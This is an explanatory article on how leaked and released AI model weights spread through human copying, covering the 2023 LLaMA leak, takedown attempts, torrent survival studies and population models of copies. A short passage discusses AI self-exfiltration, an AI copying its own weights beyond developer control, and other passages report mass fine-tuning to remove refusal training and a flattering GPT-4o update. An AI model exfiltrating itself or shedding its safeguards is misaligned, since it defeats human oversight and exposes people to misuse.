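# Human copying of leaked and released AI model weights, and whether it can be reversed

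## Model weights, and why stopping the source does not always end a harm

The weights of an AI model are the numerical parameters it acquires in training, which developers store as files. Anyone who has the files can copy them, and anyone who also has suitable hardware can run the model. A developer can stop supplying its weights, but the copies that other people already hold will keep working. This became a practical problem in 2023, when the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked onto the internet. Researchers and governments have since written a good deal about how far anyone can undo such a spread. They have also considered the possibility that an AI system might copy its own weights out of its developer's control.

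### What weights are and what running them takes

A model's weights determine what output it produces from an input, such as a user's question. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes them in a report on open models as values that encode what the model learned from its training examples. A training program adjusts these values over a vast number of examples, toward an objective the developer has set, so nobody writes them by hand.

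Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Copying the trained model takes only a download. A model with 120 billion parameters fits on a portable drive. It fills about 240 gigabytes if each parameter takes up two bytes, or about 60 gigabytes if each is stored less precisely, in half a byte.

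Running the model is harder than storing it. A holder, meaning any person or organisation that keeps a usable copy, needs software that carries out the model's calculations and processors with enough fast memory to work through the weights at a useful speed. The holder can own this hardware or rent it from a cloud company. The largest and busiest models tend to run in commercial data centres. NTIA notes that this affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests can work, presumably because an authority can find a data centre more easily than a computer in a private home. Hardware therefore limits who can use a model much more than it limits who can keep one.

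People who have a copy of a model can also alter it. They can fine-tune it (train it a little further on new data), remove some of its parameters, or merge it with another model. All of this takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. People often alter models to undo the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open text models altered for this purpose. A recall, meaning the deletion of every usable copy, would have to include these altered versions as well as the original file.

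### Who can switch a model off

Most people use AI models by sending text to a company's servers, which run the model and send text back. The weights never leave the company, so it can watch for misuse, ban a customer, or change the model for everyone at once. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

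OpenAI has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August 2025. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading the model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public host for model files. OpenAI could take the file down or publish a better one, but it could not make anybody switch. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a fix for such a model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. Deliberately publishing weights in this way is called a release, and a model whose weights are released is an open-weight model.

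"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models. A licence gives the developer grounds for legal action against a holder who breaks its terms, though NTIA notes that the terms can be hard to enforce. It does not let the developer disable that holder's copy. Some releases do not pass through a host that could later remove the file. The French company Mistral, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another.

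In a leak, the weights spread beyond the people the developer allowed to have them. The developer's legal position is better than after a release, because it never gave the public a licence, but its technical position is the same, because a leaked file runs as well as a published one and does so on hardware the developer does not control.

A leak may be worse than a planned release. Closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and a developer preparing a release can test the model with public use in mind or leave dangerous material out of its training. Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights could come without any of these precautions. They also report no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025. The LLaMA leak does not contradict this, because it followed Meta's decision to share the files with approved researchers.

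### Why some harms fade when the source stops

The obvious remedy for something harmful is to stop making it. For many pollutants this works, and a short equation shows why. Let S be the amount of the pollutant in the environment, E the amount that people emit each year, and k the fraction that natural processes remove each year. Then the stock changes at the rate

dS/dt = E − kS

Keeler, Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Optimal Control of Pollution*, built their economic analysis on an equation of this form, in which the inflow was a by-product of industry, less whatever society spent on cleaning up. With steady emissions the stock levels off at E/k, where removal just balances the inflow. Now set E to zero. Only the removal term is left, and a stock that starts at S₀ declines exponentially:

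S(t) = S₀e^(−kt)

It halves every 0.69/k years, however large it was to begin with.

Methyl chloroform is a good test of the formula. This industrial solvent damages the ozone layer, and countries phased it out under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances. Developed countries stopped producing it in January 1996. A molecule lasts about five years in the atmosphere, so k is about 0.2 a year, and with no new emissions the stock should halve every three and a half years. It should be down 96% after 16 years and 99% after 23. *Has the Montreal Protocol been successful in reducing ozone-depleting substances*, a 2022 explainer from NOAA, the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, reports a 99% fall from the peak. The 2014 edition reported 96%. Under the formula, going from 96% to 99% should take seven years, and the two editions are eight years apart.

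The fit looks slightly better than it is, because emissions never quite reached zero. Developing countries had until 2015 to stop production. The ocean had also absorbed some of the solvent and has been releasing it. In *Ocean Outgassing of Methyl Chloroform as an Underestimated Source of Emission*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) estimate that the ocean released about 500 tonnes a year in the 2010s, up to 30% of the emissions that scientists infer from the atmosphere. These emissions are small remnants of a large stock, and they slow the decline without reversing it.

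The remedy could work this well only under two conditions. The first was that every producer had to stop. The decline of CFC-11, another ozone-depleting gas, slowed between 2012 and 2018 because of production that nobody had reported under the treaty. The decline sped up again once most of that production ended.

The removal rate, k, also had to be reasonably large. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere, so a 99% fall would take some 230 years even with perfect compliance. If k is zero, stopping the source only keeps the stock from growing. The textbook chapter *Regulation Over Time* treats this as the limiting case of a persistent pollutant, one that never degrades. Such a pollutant is permanent even though it doesn't copy itself. Keeler and colleagues also mention bacterial contamination, where the removal rate may be negative because bacteria multiply. If it is, the stock grows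 even without emissions.

### What copying changes

A person can copy a file in minutes and still have it after passing it on, whereas a molecule of methyl chloroform cannot become two.

In the ozone case, the closest counterpart to a holder of model weights is the owner of an old refrigerator. Atmospheric scientists use the word "bank" for the ozone-depleting gas in existing equipment and foam, which keeps leaking for years after the factories close. Unlike a bank, which empties as it leaks, a collection of model files is not depleted by downloads. Because every holder is a possible supplier, E can remain above zero after a developer ends its own supply.

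Copies of a model's weights disappear when people delete them to free up space, when drives fail, and when newer models make old ones not worth keeping. If nobody made new copies, the number would probably fall. Whether it does fall depends on whether people lose copies faster than they make them, and the developer has little control over either rate.

This makes decisions before release more important. Keeler and colleagues similarly thought that a complete ban on the insecticide DDT might be close to the best policy because it decays so slowly, whereas society could use some of a fast-decaying pollutant and wait. On AI, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that each precaution before release matters so much because release is irreversible. NTIA adds that restricting weights will be most effective for models that have not yet been widely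 released.

The comparison with pollution has a serious limit, because the number of copies of a model does not measure the harm they do. Twice as much methyl chloroform in the air does roughly twice the damage, so S can stand for the harm. But a million copies of a model on idle drives hurt nobody, while a single copy might be enough for a capable group with a bad purpose. Much of the writing on open models blurs this difference by using one word for both the number of copies and the harm.

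### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People who call the spread of weights "irreversible" may mean that nobody can recall the file, that nobody can restrict access to it, or that nobody can undo the harm. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

There is a very strong case that nobody can recall a widely downloaded file. Bengio and colleagues write that there is no way to roll back all existing copies, and Casper and colleagues write that no reliable method prevents people from using and sharing the copies they have. A recall would require a list of everyone who holds the model, including those who got it from a friend or saved it under another name, and no such list exists. One overlooked drive would make the recall fail, and even if every copy were gone, nobody could confirm it.

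Access to a model can be reduced even if the model is impossible to destroy, and fewer people use one that is hard to find and expensive to run. When a host deletes a file, many people stop looking because they do not know where else to look or do not care to. Bengio and colleagues call such removals a significant barrier to casual malicious users, while accepting that a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has rehosted or kept. GitHub, the software-hosting company, made a related point in comments to NTIA. It said that most things people post online stay obscure, and that a model becomes widely available only if platforms and communities spread it. GitHub has an interest in arguing that publication alone is not the danger, but the observation seems right.

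Whether anyone can undo the harm depends on things outside the weights file. If holders use a model to break into computer networks, victims can restore their systems from offline backups, and software companies can fix the flaws that the attackers used. The weights can then do less harm than before, even though the holders still have them. Stockpiled vaccines and medicines would serve the same purpose against an engineered disease. Bengio and colleagues discuss such measures as forms of resilience, and acknowledge that there is little evidence yet of how well they work against harms from AI. Some losses, such as a death in an attack that a model made possible, are permanent even if the model ran on its developer's servers and the developer shut it down within the hour.

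So weights can be impossible to recall and still be harmless. OpenAI published the weights of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and nobody could now gather up every copy, but there seems to be little reason to try. A model can also cause irreversible harm even if its weights never leave its developer's control.

### People copying and systems copying

Model weights multiply only when something copies them. This makes them different from pollutants, which fade because they cannot multiply, and from bacteria, which persist because they multiply by themselves. So far, people have done nearly all of the copying, for research or business, out of curiosity, or because they dislike being denied access.

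An AI system could conceivably copy its own weights to computers that its developer does not control, which is called self-exfiltration. No person would have to steal or publish the file.

Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI, gave the idea prominence in a 2023 post titled *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*. By then, several groups had begun to measure dangerous abilities in language models, including the ability to replicate and adapt without human help. Finding out how far current systems can do this takes experiments. But no experiment on AI systems is needed to answer a prior question, which is whether copying by people is enough to make stopping the source fail, or whether the harmful thing must copy itself. If copying by people is enough, weights can already be beyond recall without any system having copied itself out, and the special danger of self-exfiltration must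 lie in something other than the permanence of the file.

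## The 2023 LLaMA leak

LLaMA is the best-documented case of people copying a model against its developer's wishes. In November 2022, Meta had publicly released the weights of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts. Galactica cited papers that did not exist and described the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta shut it down after three days of criticism. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that this experience led Meta to restrict access to its next model, LLaMA.

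### From an application form to a torrent

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would offer the weights under a noncommercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, and decide case by case who got them. Approved applicants received a link and downloaded the files to their own computers, so Meta had to rely on them not to share the files.

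About a week after Meta released LLaMA, someone posted a torrent of it, a link for downloading it over BitTorrent, on the anonymous message board 4chan. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date the leak to Friday, 3 March. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that the first post went up on Thursday evening, with only the smallest and largest models. Several torrents soon circulated, and someone filed a pull request (a proposed change to a software project) asking Meta to add a torrent link to its LLaMA page on GitHub.

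Meta did not deny the leak. It told reporters that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that it still thought it had struck the right balance between responsibility and openness. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes users putting copies on GitHub and Hugging Face while Meta sent takedown requests. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, posted the text of one request and warned users against uploading the weights, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

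People also made the models easier to run. At first the 65-billion-parameter version seemed to need eight of Nvidia's A100 data-centre processors. Within days a user reported running it on one, rented for $1.50 an hour, by storing each parameter in one byte instead of two. The programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a laptop. He wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that he had been waiting for a useful model small enough to run at home, and now he had one. Hardware became less of an obstacle while Meta was still trying to limit access to the file.

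### Closing the link

The closest thing to a controlled test of cutting off the source came over the weekend after the torrent appeared. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, had started downloading LLaMA through BitTorrent and did not want to wait for it to finish. He looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working link to Meta's own server. The leaker had apparently left their personal download link in the torrent by accident.

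Presser wrote a short script that used the link to download all four models, and published it on GitHub as "llama-dl". The files totaled 235,164,838,073 bytes (219 GiB), almost exactly two bytes for each of the models' 118 billion parameters. The download from Meta's server took about 19 minutes. At the speed Presser was seeing on BitTorrent, it would have taken about six hours.

Meta shut the link off within two hours of Presser's announcement. The early version of the project page (Presser 2023, *llama-dl*) records at 2:43 a.m. that the link was dead. By the next entry, at 3:58, he had copied everything to a Cloudflare storage service and pointed the script there. In an interview transcript he posted under his username, shawwn, Presser says he was at a party when the link died and ran down to the basement to set up the replacement.

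Meta quickly closed the link. This was the easiest step available to it, because the link was on its own server and closing it didn't require a court or another company's cooperation. The closure made very little difference because Presser already had the files. Downloading them from Cloudflare took about an hour and a half, much slower than from Meta but still faster than the torrent.

Meta could not stop Presser, but the cost of hosting might have. Storage companies usually charge for every gigabyte downloaded, and he reckoned that hosting a popular model could cost thousands of dollars. Cloudflare's service had no such charge. He assumed that thousands of people then downloaded LLaMA through his script, but there is no reliable count of how many people obtained the model in those weeks.

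Presser also thought Meta could easily identify the leaker by checking the link in the torrent against its list of approved applicants. That might have been useful for punishing the leaker or choosing future applicants more carefully, but it would not have retrieved any copies.

### The notice against llama-dl

On 20 March, the company OpSec Online sent GitHub a notice on Meta's behalf under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that gives hosts a strong reason to remove material when a copyright owner complains. In the notice, Meta (2023) claimed copyright in LLaMA and listed one address, that of llama-dl, but said that most of the project's "forks", the copies made by other GitHub users, infringed just as much. Under its rule for large networks of forks, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 linked repositories, including the original.

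GitHub removed 403 copies of the instructions for downloading LLaMA, not copies of the model itself. The archived llama-dl repository contains two small files, a page of explanation and the download script. The weights were on Cloudflare's servers and on the computers of people using BitTorrent, so a notice to GitHub could not remove them.

Presser filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarised reporting by Business Insider. The argument is serious because US copyright protects expression by a human author, and a model's weights are calculated by a program, largely from text that other people wrote. Meta could have answered that its engineers made creative choices about the data and the model's design, but it would have had to persuade a judge that those choices gave it a copyright in the resulting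 numbers.

According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the company restores disputed material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court. GitHub restored llama-dl, and Plagiarism Today found no sign of further legal action by Meta. In November 2025 the repository was public under the same username, shawwn, and its front page still described the download script.

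The notice also caused Meta some embarrassment when three authors sued the company in July 2023 for training LLaMA on their books without permission. Kadrey, Silverman and Golden (2023) cited the notice to GitHub in their *Complaint* as an example of Meta claiming copyright in the model, and argued that the claim was false because the model was derived from their work. A judge dismissed that part of the case in November 2023. Whether anyone owns a copyright in model weights remained undecided, so a campaign of takedowns would have a weak legal basis.

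### Who obeyed

Enforcement mostly affected people who were trying to respect Meta's licence. Researchers at Stanford had trained a version of LLaMA, called Alpaca, to follow instructions. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that they withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Other groups published only the numerical differences between their model's weights and LLaMA's, so users needed the original weights to reconstruct the model. People who did not care about the licence uploaded complete models.

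Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, because the general public still had limited access to the model while any malicious person who looked for it could get it. This slightly overstates the problem, since removing the obvious links probably deterred some malicious people who were unwilling to search harder. But he was right about the direction of the effect, because a rule that only scrupulous people follow excludes the people whose use is least worrying.

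The prospect of takedowns encouraged some copying. In the Hugging Face discussion *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?*, started by edmundronald, another user asked why anyone would want a torrent when the site's own download was so fast. A third user suggested that a torrent would protect the file if Meta sent a copyright notice. A torrent already existed by then. In another discussion, *Legal issue(s)*, users argued about whether a derivative containing the full LLaMA weights could lawfully stay on the site, until a member of Hugging Face's staff reminded them of the site's code of conduct.

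Nobody organised the spread of the LLaMA weights. The leaker and Presser had different motives, as did the people who converted the files to other formats and those who made spare torrents, and most of them had probably never met. Presser wanted to try the largest model and thought hobbyists deserved the same tools as professionals. Others wanted a chatbot or resented Meta. Each could copy the files independently, so Meta could not have stopped the spread by persuading or suing any one of them.

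### Meta's change of course

On 6 June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In the letter, which Hawley's Senate office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After ‘Leak’* (2023), they put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta had handed out the weights with so few safeguards that it should have known they would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and what it had done to track the model's use, and they requested any takedown notices it had sent. They also wrote that models of this kind, once public, would always be available to bad actors.

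After the leak, Meta's leaders held weekly calls about whether to release the next version of LLaMA openly. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that trying to restrict LLaMA had felt "a bit like Swiss cheese". Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, said the demand for the leaked model had surprised Meta's leaders. Developers and companies wanted a capable model that they could adapt and run themselves, and they were writing to Zuckerberg and LeCun to ask for one. Some executives worried about legal liability if someone used an open model for hacking, and about how Meta would make money from something it gave away.

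Zuckerberg decided to release Llama 2 openly, and on 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta made it available for anyone to download. It was free for research and most commercial use, with the main exception being companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

LeCun and his colleague Joelle Pineau had already wanted an open release, and Meta had published earlier models openly, so the leak did not necessarily force Meta into openness. Within days of the leak, Guzman (2023) noted in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that Meta did not intend to give up its open research. The executives who spoke to Goldman were also looking back from late 2024, when Llama was a great success and the decision was easy to be proud of. The leak probably did give supporters of openness the proof they had lacked that many people wanted the model.

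### The copies that remain

Unauthorised copies of the original LLaMA appear to have survived into 2026. In June 2026 Featherless, a company that runs open-weight models for its customers, was listing *LLaMA 7B HF*, a third party's conversion of the 7-billion-parameter model. In May it was also listing *learnanything/llama-7b-huggingface*, a copy that another user had published in April 2023. Featherless has little reason to advertise a model it cannot obtain, though a listing does not quite prove that a download works.

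The evidence for the larger models is older. In November 2024, Neko-Institute-of-Science's *LLaMA-7B-HF* page on Hugging Face linked to a torrent of all four sizes. A torrent link works only while somebody is sharing the files, so the link does not show that the 65-billion-parameter model was available then. Somebody very likely kept a copy, given how many people downloaded it, but a stranger may not be able to find a private copy.

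By April 2025, hardly anyone wanted the leaked weights. *LLama 7B Hugging Face model* was still online, with three downloads in the previous month. The page includes a promise from its uploader to delete the weights if they violate a policy and someone gets in touch. Meta seems not to have asked, and it had little apparent reason to, since it had been giving away better models for almost two years.

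The leak is limited evidence about whether weights can be recalled, because Meta did not try very hard to remove the copies. A determined attempt would have included suing people who uploaded the weights, following the files from host to host, and keeping this up for years. Meta sent some takedown notices, did not go to court when it received a counter-notice, and then published a successor that removed most of its reason to continue. How many public copies would have survived a more serious campaign is unknown. The case does show that copies can outlast a half-hearted one, and that within hours of a leak, closing the original source can be too late to stop the spread.

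### NovelAI and Mistral

Vice called the LLaMA leak the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, and other outlets repeated the claim. The claim depends on the words "major technology firm", because a small company's model had leaked five months earlier. In October 2022, somebody broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells AI tools for writing stories and drawing anime-style pictures. Its image model, an altered version of the open-weight model Stable Diffusion, was soon circulating by torrent.

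NovelAI announced the breach, kept selling its service and built new models. Hobbyists merged the leaked weights with other image models and then merged the results again, until many popular anime models contained some of NovelAI's work. Removing the original file from every host would have left all of these models in place. Because the weights were taken in a break-in, the case also seems to conflict with the statement in the *International AI Safety Report* that no confirmed theft was known, though that statement may refer only to the most advanced models.

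The French company Mistral had a leak more like Meta's. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that it closely resembled Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The leaked file was a compressed copy of an older model, which Mistral had built by further training Llama 2, the model Meta released after its own leak.

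Mensch said the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a developer trace a copy's source. Like the personal link in the LLaMA torrent, the watermark could help identify a leaker but could not disable the file. Mensch does not seem to have wanted it disabled. His comment on the Hugging Face page did not ask for the model's removal and suggested, apparently in good humour, that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

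## How people multiply copies, and how copies die out

Since Meta lost interest in the surviving copies of LLaMA, what happens to them has been up to the people who hold and share them.

### From one download to many holders

Most people download models from a hosting site. Dragonfly's *P2P Accelerated AI Model Downloads* (2026), which announces a tool for fetching large files, names Hugging Face and ModelScope as the two largest sources.

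In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads from Hugging Face by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. The number of holders is much harder to know. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so a company whose software tests fetch the same small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year without adding a holder. Another company might download a large model once and copy it to a thousand machines. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads, and automated requests probably inflate their counts the most.

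Some holders publish their copies, which is called mirroring. In July 2026 Pinokio described Hugging Mirror, a small program that copies a model from someone else's Hugging Face account into the user's own. Pinokio's stated reason was that publishers sometimes change their minds and take models down.

Other holders compress the model. *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, the front page of Pirate Face, a site that offers models over BitTorrent, lists the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8-27B at 56 gigabytes and a compressed version at 12. The compressed version uses about three and a half bits per parameter instead of sixteen. Nobody can restore the lost precision from the smaller file, but many more people have 12 gigabytes to spare, and the compressed version may run on hardware that could not run the original.

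Derivatives spread the weights further. A fully fine-tuned model contains a complete, altered set of weights, while an adapter contains only a small set of changes and does not work without the original model. Most derivatives come from very few models. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of the fine-tuned models on the site. Downloads were even more concentrated, with 249 of 714,018 models accounting for 80%. A few hundred models therefore have a great many copies while hundreds of thousands have hardly any, so a claim about how long models last may be true of only one of these groups.

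### How a torrent works

People can download a file from a host only as long as the host keeps it. With BitTorrent, downloaders supply the file to one another, so they don't depend on the host.

*The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008) describes how to create a torrent. A program divides the file into pieces of equal size and computes a hash of each one. A hash is a short number calculated from data, and any change to the data will almost certainly change it. The torrent is a small file that contains the names, sizes and hashes. If the pieces are 16 mebibytes each, the 56-gigabyte Qwen model has about 3,300 of them, and their hashes total only 67 kilobytes.

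Someone who wants the model opens the torrent in a BitTorrent program. The program contacts a tracker, a server that lists the computers currently sharing the file (the swarm), and gets their addresses. It then requests pieces from several of them, checks each piece against its hash, and offers the finished pieces to others. It sends data mostly to the computers that send it data fastest, so people have a reason to upload while they are still downloading. A computer with every piece is called a seeder. The system's weak point is that a seeder's owner gains nothing more by staying connected.

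The tracker does not store any of the model. It identifies a torrent by its info-hash, a hash of the section of the torrent file that lists the file names, sizes and piece hashes. The tracker's address is outside that section, so if the tracker shuts down, anyone with the section can make a torrent file that has the same info-hash but points to a new tracker. Seeders can join the new tracker with the files they already have. Downloaders don't need to trust whoever runs it, because they can check every piece against its hash.

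Many swarms can also work without a tracker. Hearn's *BitTorrent Specification* explains that the info-hash also identifies a torrent in the DHT, a directory that users' computers maintain among themselves.

Closing a tracker may make a swarm harder to find, but the file becomes unavailable only when the connected computers together no longer hold every piece. Downloaders can use the hashes to check that a piece is genuine, but not to recreate a missing one.

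### When copying outruns deletion

A simple model from the mathematics of populations, the birth–death process, shows what keeps a file in existence. Suppose that each holder creates b new holders a year and deletes their own copy at rate d, so that a copy lasts 1/d years on average. With N holders, the expected number changes at the rate

dN/dt = (b − d)N

This is the earlier pollution equation with no emissions and with d − b as the removal rate k. If people copy the weights faster than they delete them, k is negative and the number of copies grows.

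Growth on average does not guarantee survival, because a single holder may delete the file before passing it on. Let q be the probability that one holder's copy, and every copy descended from it, eventually disappears. The next thing to happen is either a deletion, with probability d/(b + d), or a new copy, with probability b/(b + d). After a new copy there are two holders, and both lines have to die out, which has probability q². So

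q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)]q²

The two solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b. If b is greater than d, the correct solution is q = d/b, and the lines of copies that start from N independent holders all die out with probability (d/b)^N.

If b = 1 and d = 0.8, the average holder passes on one copy a year and keeps their own for 15 months. A file with one holder then has an 80% chance of dying out. With ten holders the chance is 11%, and with 100 it is about 2 in 10 billion. In this model, a leaked file is therefore much more likely to die out in its early days, while few people hold it.

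If b is less than d, the file is certain to die out, though it can take decades. Suppose 10,000 people have a model, b is 0.2 and d is 0.5. The expected number of copies is multiplied by e^(−0.3) each year and reaches one after ln(10,000)/0.3 years, or about 31 years. Even then, there is a 45% chance that somebody still has the file. An authority that wanted to be 95% sure it was gone would have to wait about 39 years. Preventing all new copying from the start would shorten the 31 years to about 18. That is still very slow, because blocking distribution doesn't make people delete the copies they already have.

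These rates are only illustrations, since nobody seems to have measured b or d for holders of model weights. The model also leaves out the host, from which most new holders get their copies. If the host supplies E new holders a year, the equation becomes

dN/dt = E + (b − d)N

When b is less than d, the number of holders levels off at E/(d − b). At the same rates, a host that supplied 3,000 new holders a year would keep the total at 10,000, and the 31-year decline would begin once the host removed the file. So a model can seem to spread by itself when it depends on a steady supply from one website.

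### Copies that share a fate

The formula (d/b)^N multiplies the holders' chances together, which is valid only if they lose their copies independently. Suppose a hundred people keep their copies on one host that has a 1% chance each year of closing or deleting everything. The chance of losing all the copies in a year is then at least 1%, however many more people store copies there.

Volunteers keep copies of 15 models, including a large one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in a Hugging Face account called *backups*. In the account's description, they ask Hugging Face not to delete it, arguing that the site's storage system should need no extra space for the copies. If they are right, the backup and the original are largely the same stored data under two names. Such a backup protects against a publisher withdrawing a model, but not against Hugging Face removing it.

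Holders can also lose interest together. When a better model comes out, thousands of people may delete the old one in the same month and stop recommending it. This raises d and lowers b for everyone at once.

The risk of losing a file can lead people to copy it. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Without the ban, they might have left the files where they were. The ban also left those files dependent on a single host again.

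### How long torrents last

Many files shared on BitTorrent did not stay available for long. Two groups of researchers measured this in 2008 and 2009, when BitTorrent carried a large part of the world's internet traffic. Their results are relevant here because people who think weights can never disappear often compare them with pirated films and software.

*Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability* (Kaune, Cuevas Rumín and colleagues, 2009) followed 46,227 torrents from Mininova, then a leading torrent site. Within a month, 38% had lost all their seeders, the users who share a complete copy. In a closer study of several hundred torrents, three quarters of the seeders stayed online for less than four hours. When a download stalled for lack of seeders, 89% of the people affected gave up. When they left, the pieces of the file they had been sharing were no longer available from them, which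 made it harder for those still waiting to finish.

Menasche, Rocha and colleagues (2009), in *Content Availability and Bundling in Swarming Systems*, got similar results from 45,693 swarms. Fewer than 35% had a seeder throughout their first month. Over the seven months of the study, almost 80% of the swarms had no seeder 80% of the time.

Both studies measured whether a stranger could get the file at a given moment, not whether copies of it existed, so a dead torrent is good evidence that the file has become harder to get but weak evidence that it is gone. Kaune and colleagues found that 64% of the torrents that lost their seeders later got one back, probably because many BitTorrent programs resume sharing old files when their owners restart them. In those cases the file had been on somebody's disk all along. Of the seederless torrents they examined closely, 14% never became unavailable,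 because the people still downloading had all the pieces between them.

Popularity made an enormous difference. Menasche and colleagues derived a formula for how long a swarm keeps a file available after its publisher leaves. If r new people arrive each day and each stays for T days, the average is

(e^(rT) − 1)/r days

With one arrival a day and a stay of one day, the file lasts 1.7 days. If people stay for five days it lasts 147 days, and if they stay for ten it lasts 60 years. The formula assumes that people keep arriving at the same rate, so no real torrent should be expected to follow it to the end. Kaune and colleagues found that the gaps between arrivals grew exponentially as a torrent aged. The formula still explains why similar files can last for such different lengths of time, since a modest increase in how often people arrive or how long they stay changes the result from days to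 decades.

It also explains why collections survive better than single files. On one day in May 2009, 62% of all book torrents had no seeder, compared with 36% of torrents containing large collections of books. A person who wants any one of the books joins the swarm for all of them, and stays longer because the download is bigger. Putting K equally popular files in one torrent multiplies both r and T by K, so the exponent rises by a factor of K². A torrent with all four sizes of LLaMA has the same advantage over four separate torrents. Publishers may also take more care of collections, which would account for part of the difference among the book torrents.

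### Torrent collections for AI models

Volunteers have tried several times to build a lasting BitTorrent archive of open models. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* lists LlamaTor, a project that began in September 2023, with its last code update in January 2025. A copy of another group's Hugging Face page, *AI Torrent*, saved in April 2025, shows no activity after June 2024. Hugging Face worked well throughout, so most people had little use for an alternative.

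Pirate Face is the most ambitious attempt so far. In September 2026 it advertised more than 669,000 permissively licensed models that it could offer as torrents, but its live list suggests that few people were sharing even the prominent ones. Of the nine models on the front page, eight had between one and nine seeders, and the ninth showed no number. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765-gigabyte file with almost half a million recorded downloads, had one seeder.

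Pirate Face's torrents can fetch data directly from Hugging Face as well as from seeders. This makes them more reliable today, but a torrent with only one seeder can appear healthy until Hugging Face removes the model. After that, the torrent depends on one person's computer.

A smaller site, LibreAGI, tries to solve this problem by paying attention to rarity. It is a private tracker, open only to approved or invited members. In *LibreAGI*, Park (2026) found 33 entries in the site's public catalogue on 30 November 2026. They totalled about 936 gigabytes, so the whole archive would fit on one ordinary drive. In 23 of the entries, somebody had altered the model to stop it from refusing requests.

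Members of LibreAGI earn credit for seeding, based on the model's size and how long they share it. A member with the only live copy earns four times the basic rate. The birth–death model suggests that this design is sensible, because the reward is highest when a file has very few holders and is in danger of being lost. Kaune and colleagues had earlier simulated a related scheme, in which users got better service in return for their past contributions to any torrent. Files were available 99% of the time, although 56% of users had slower downloads. Without the scheme, users would have had to seed for ten times as long to achieve the same availability.

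LibreAGI also publishes the section of each torrent that determines its info-hash, so other people could rebuild the swarms if the site closed. The credits would be harder to rebuild, because members of a private tracker lose their record of contributions when it shuts down (Wicht, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Persistent BitTorrent Trackers*). A closure might therefore remove people's reason to keep a rare model just when its survival most depended on them.

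Neither site has yet shown that it can preserve a model on its own. Park could not check how much seeding took place on LibreAGI because only members can see it. All 30 Hugging Face repositories that its catalogue cites were still online on 1 December.

### How interest in a model fades

The number of people who use a model usually rises quickly and then declines. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, traced this pattern for 62 language models by identifying which of the more than 108,000 papers citing them had used them in research. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and use of those released in 2023 after about a year and a half. A model's lifespan, which the paper defines as the time its use stays above half of its peak, was 23% shorter with each later year of release, so a model lasts less than half as long as one released three years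 earlier.

Bhandari and colleagues describe the same rise and slowdown with an equation that other researchers had developed for citations of scientific papers. The number of fine-tuned models that people have made from a base model t months after its release is

c(t) = e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1

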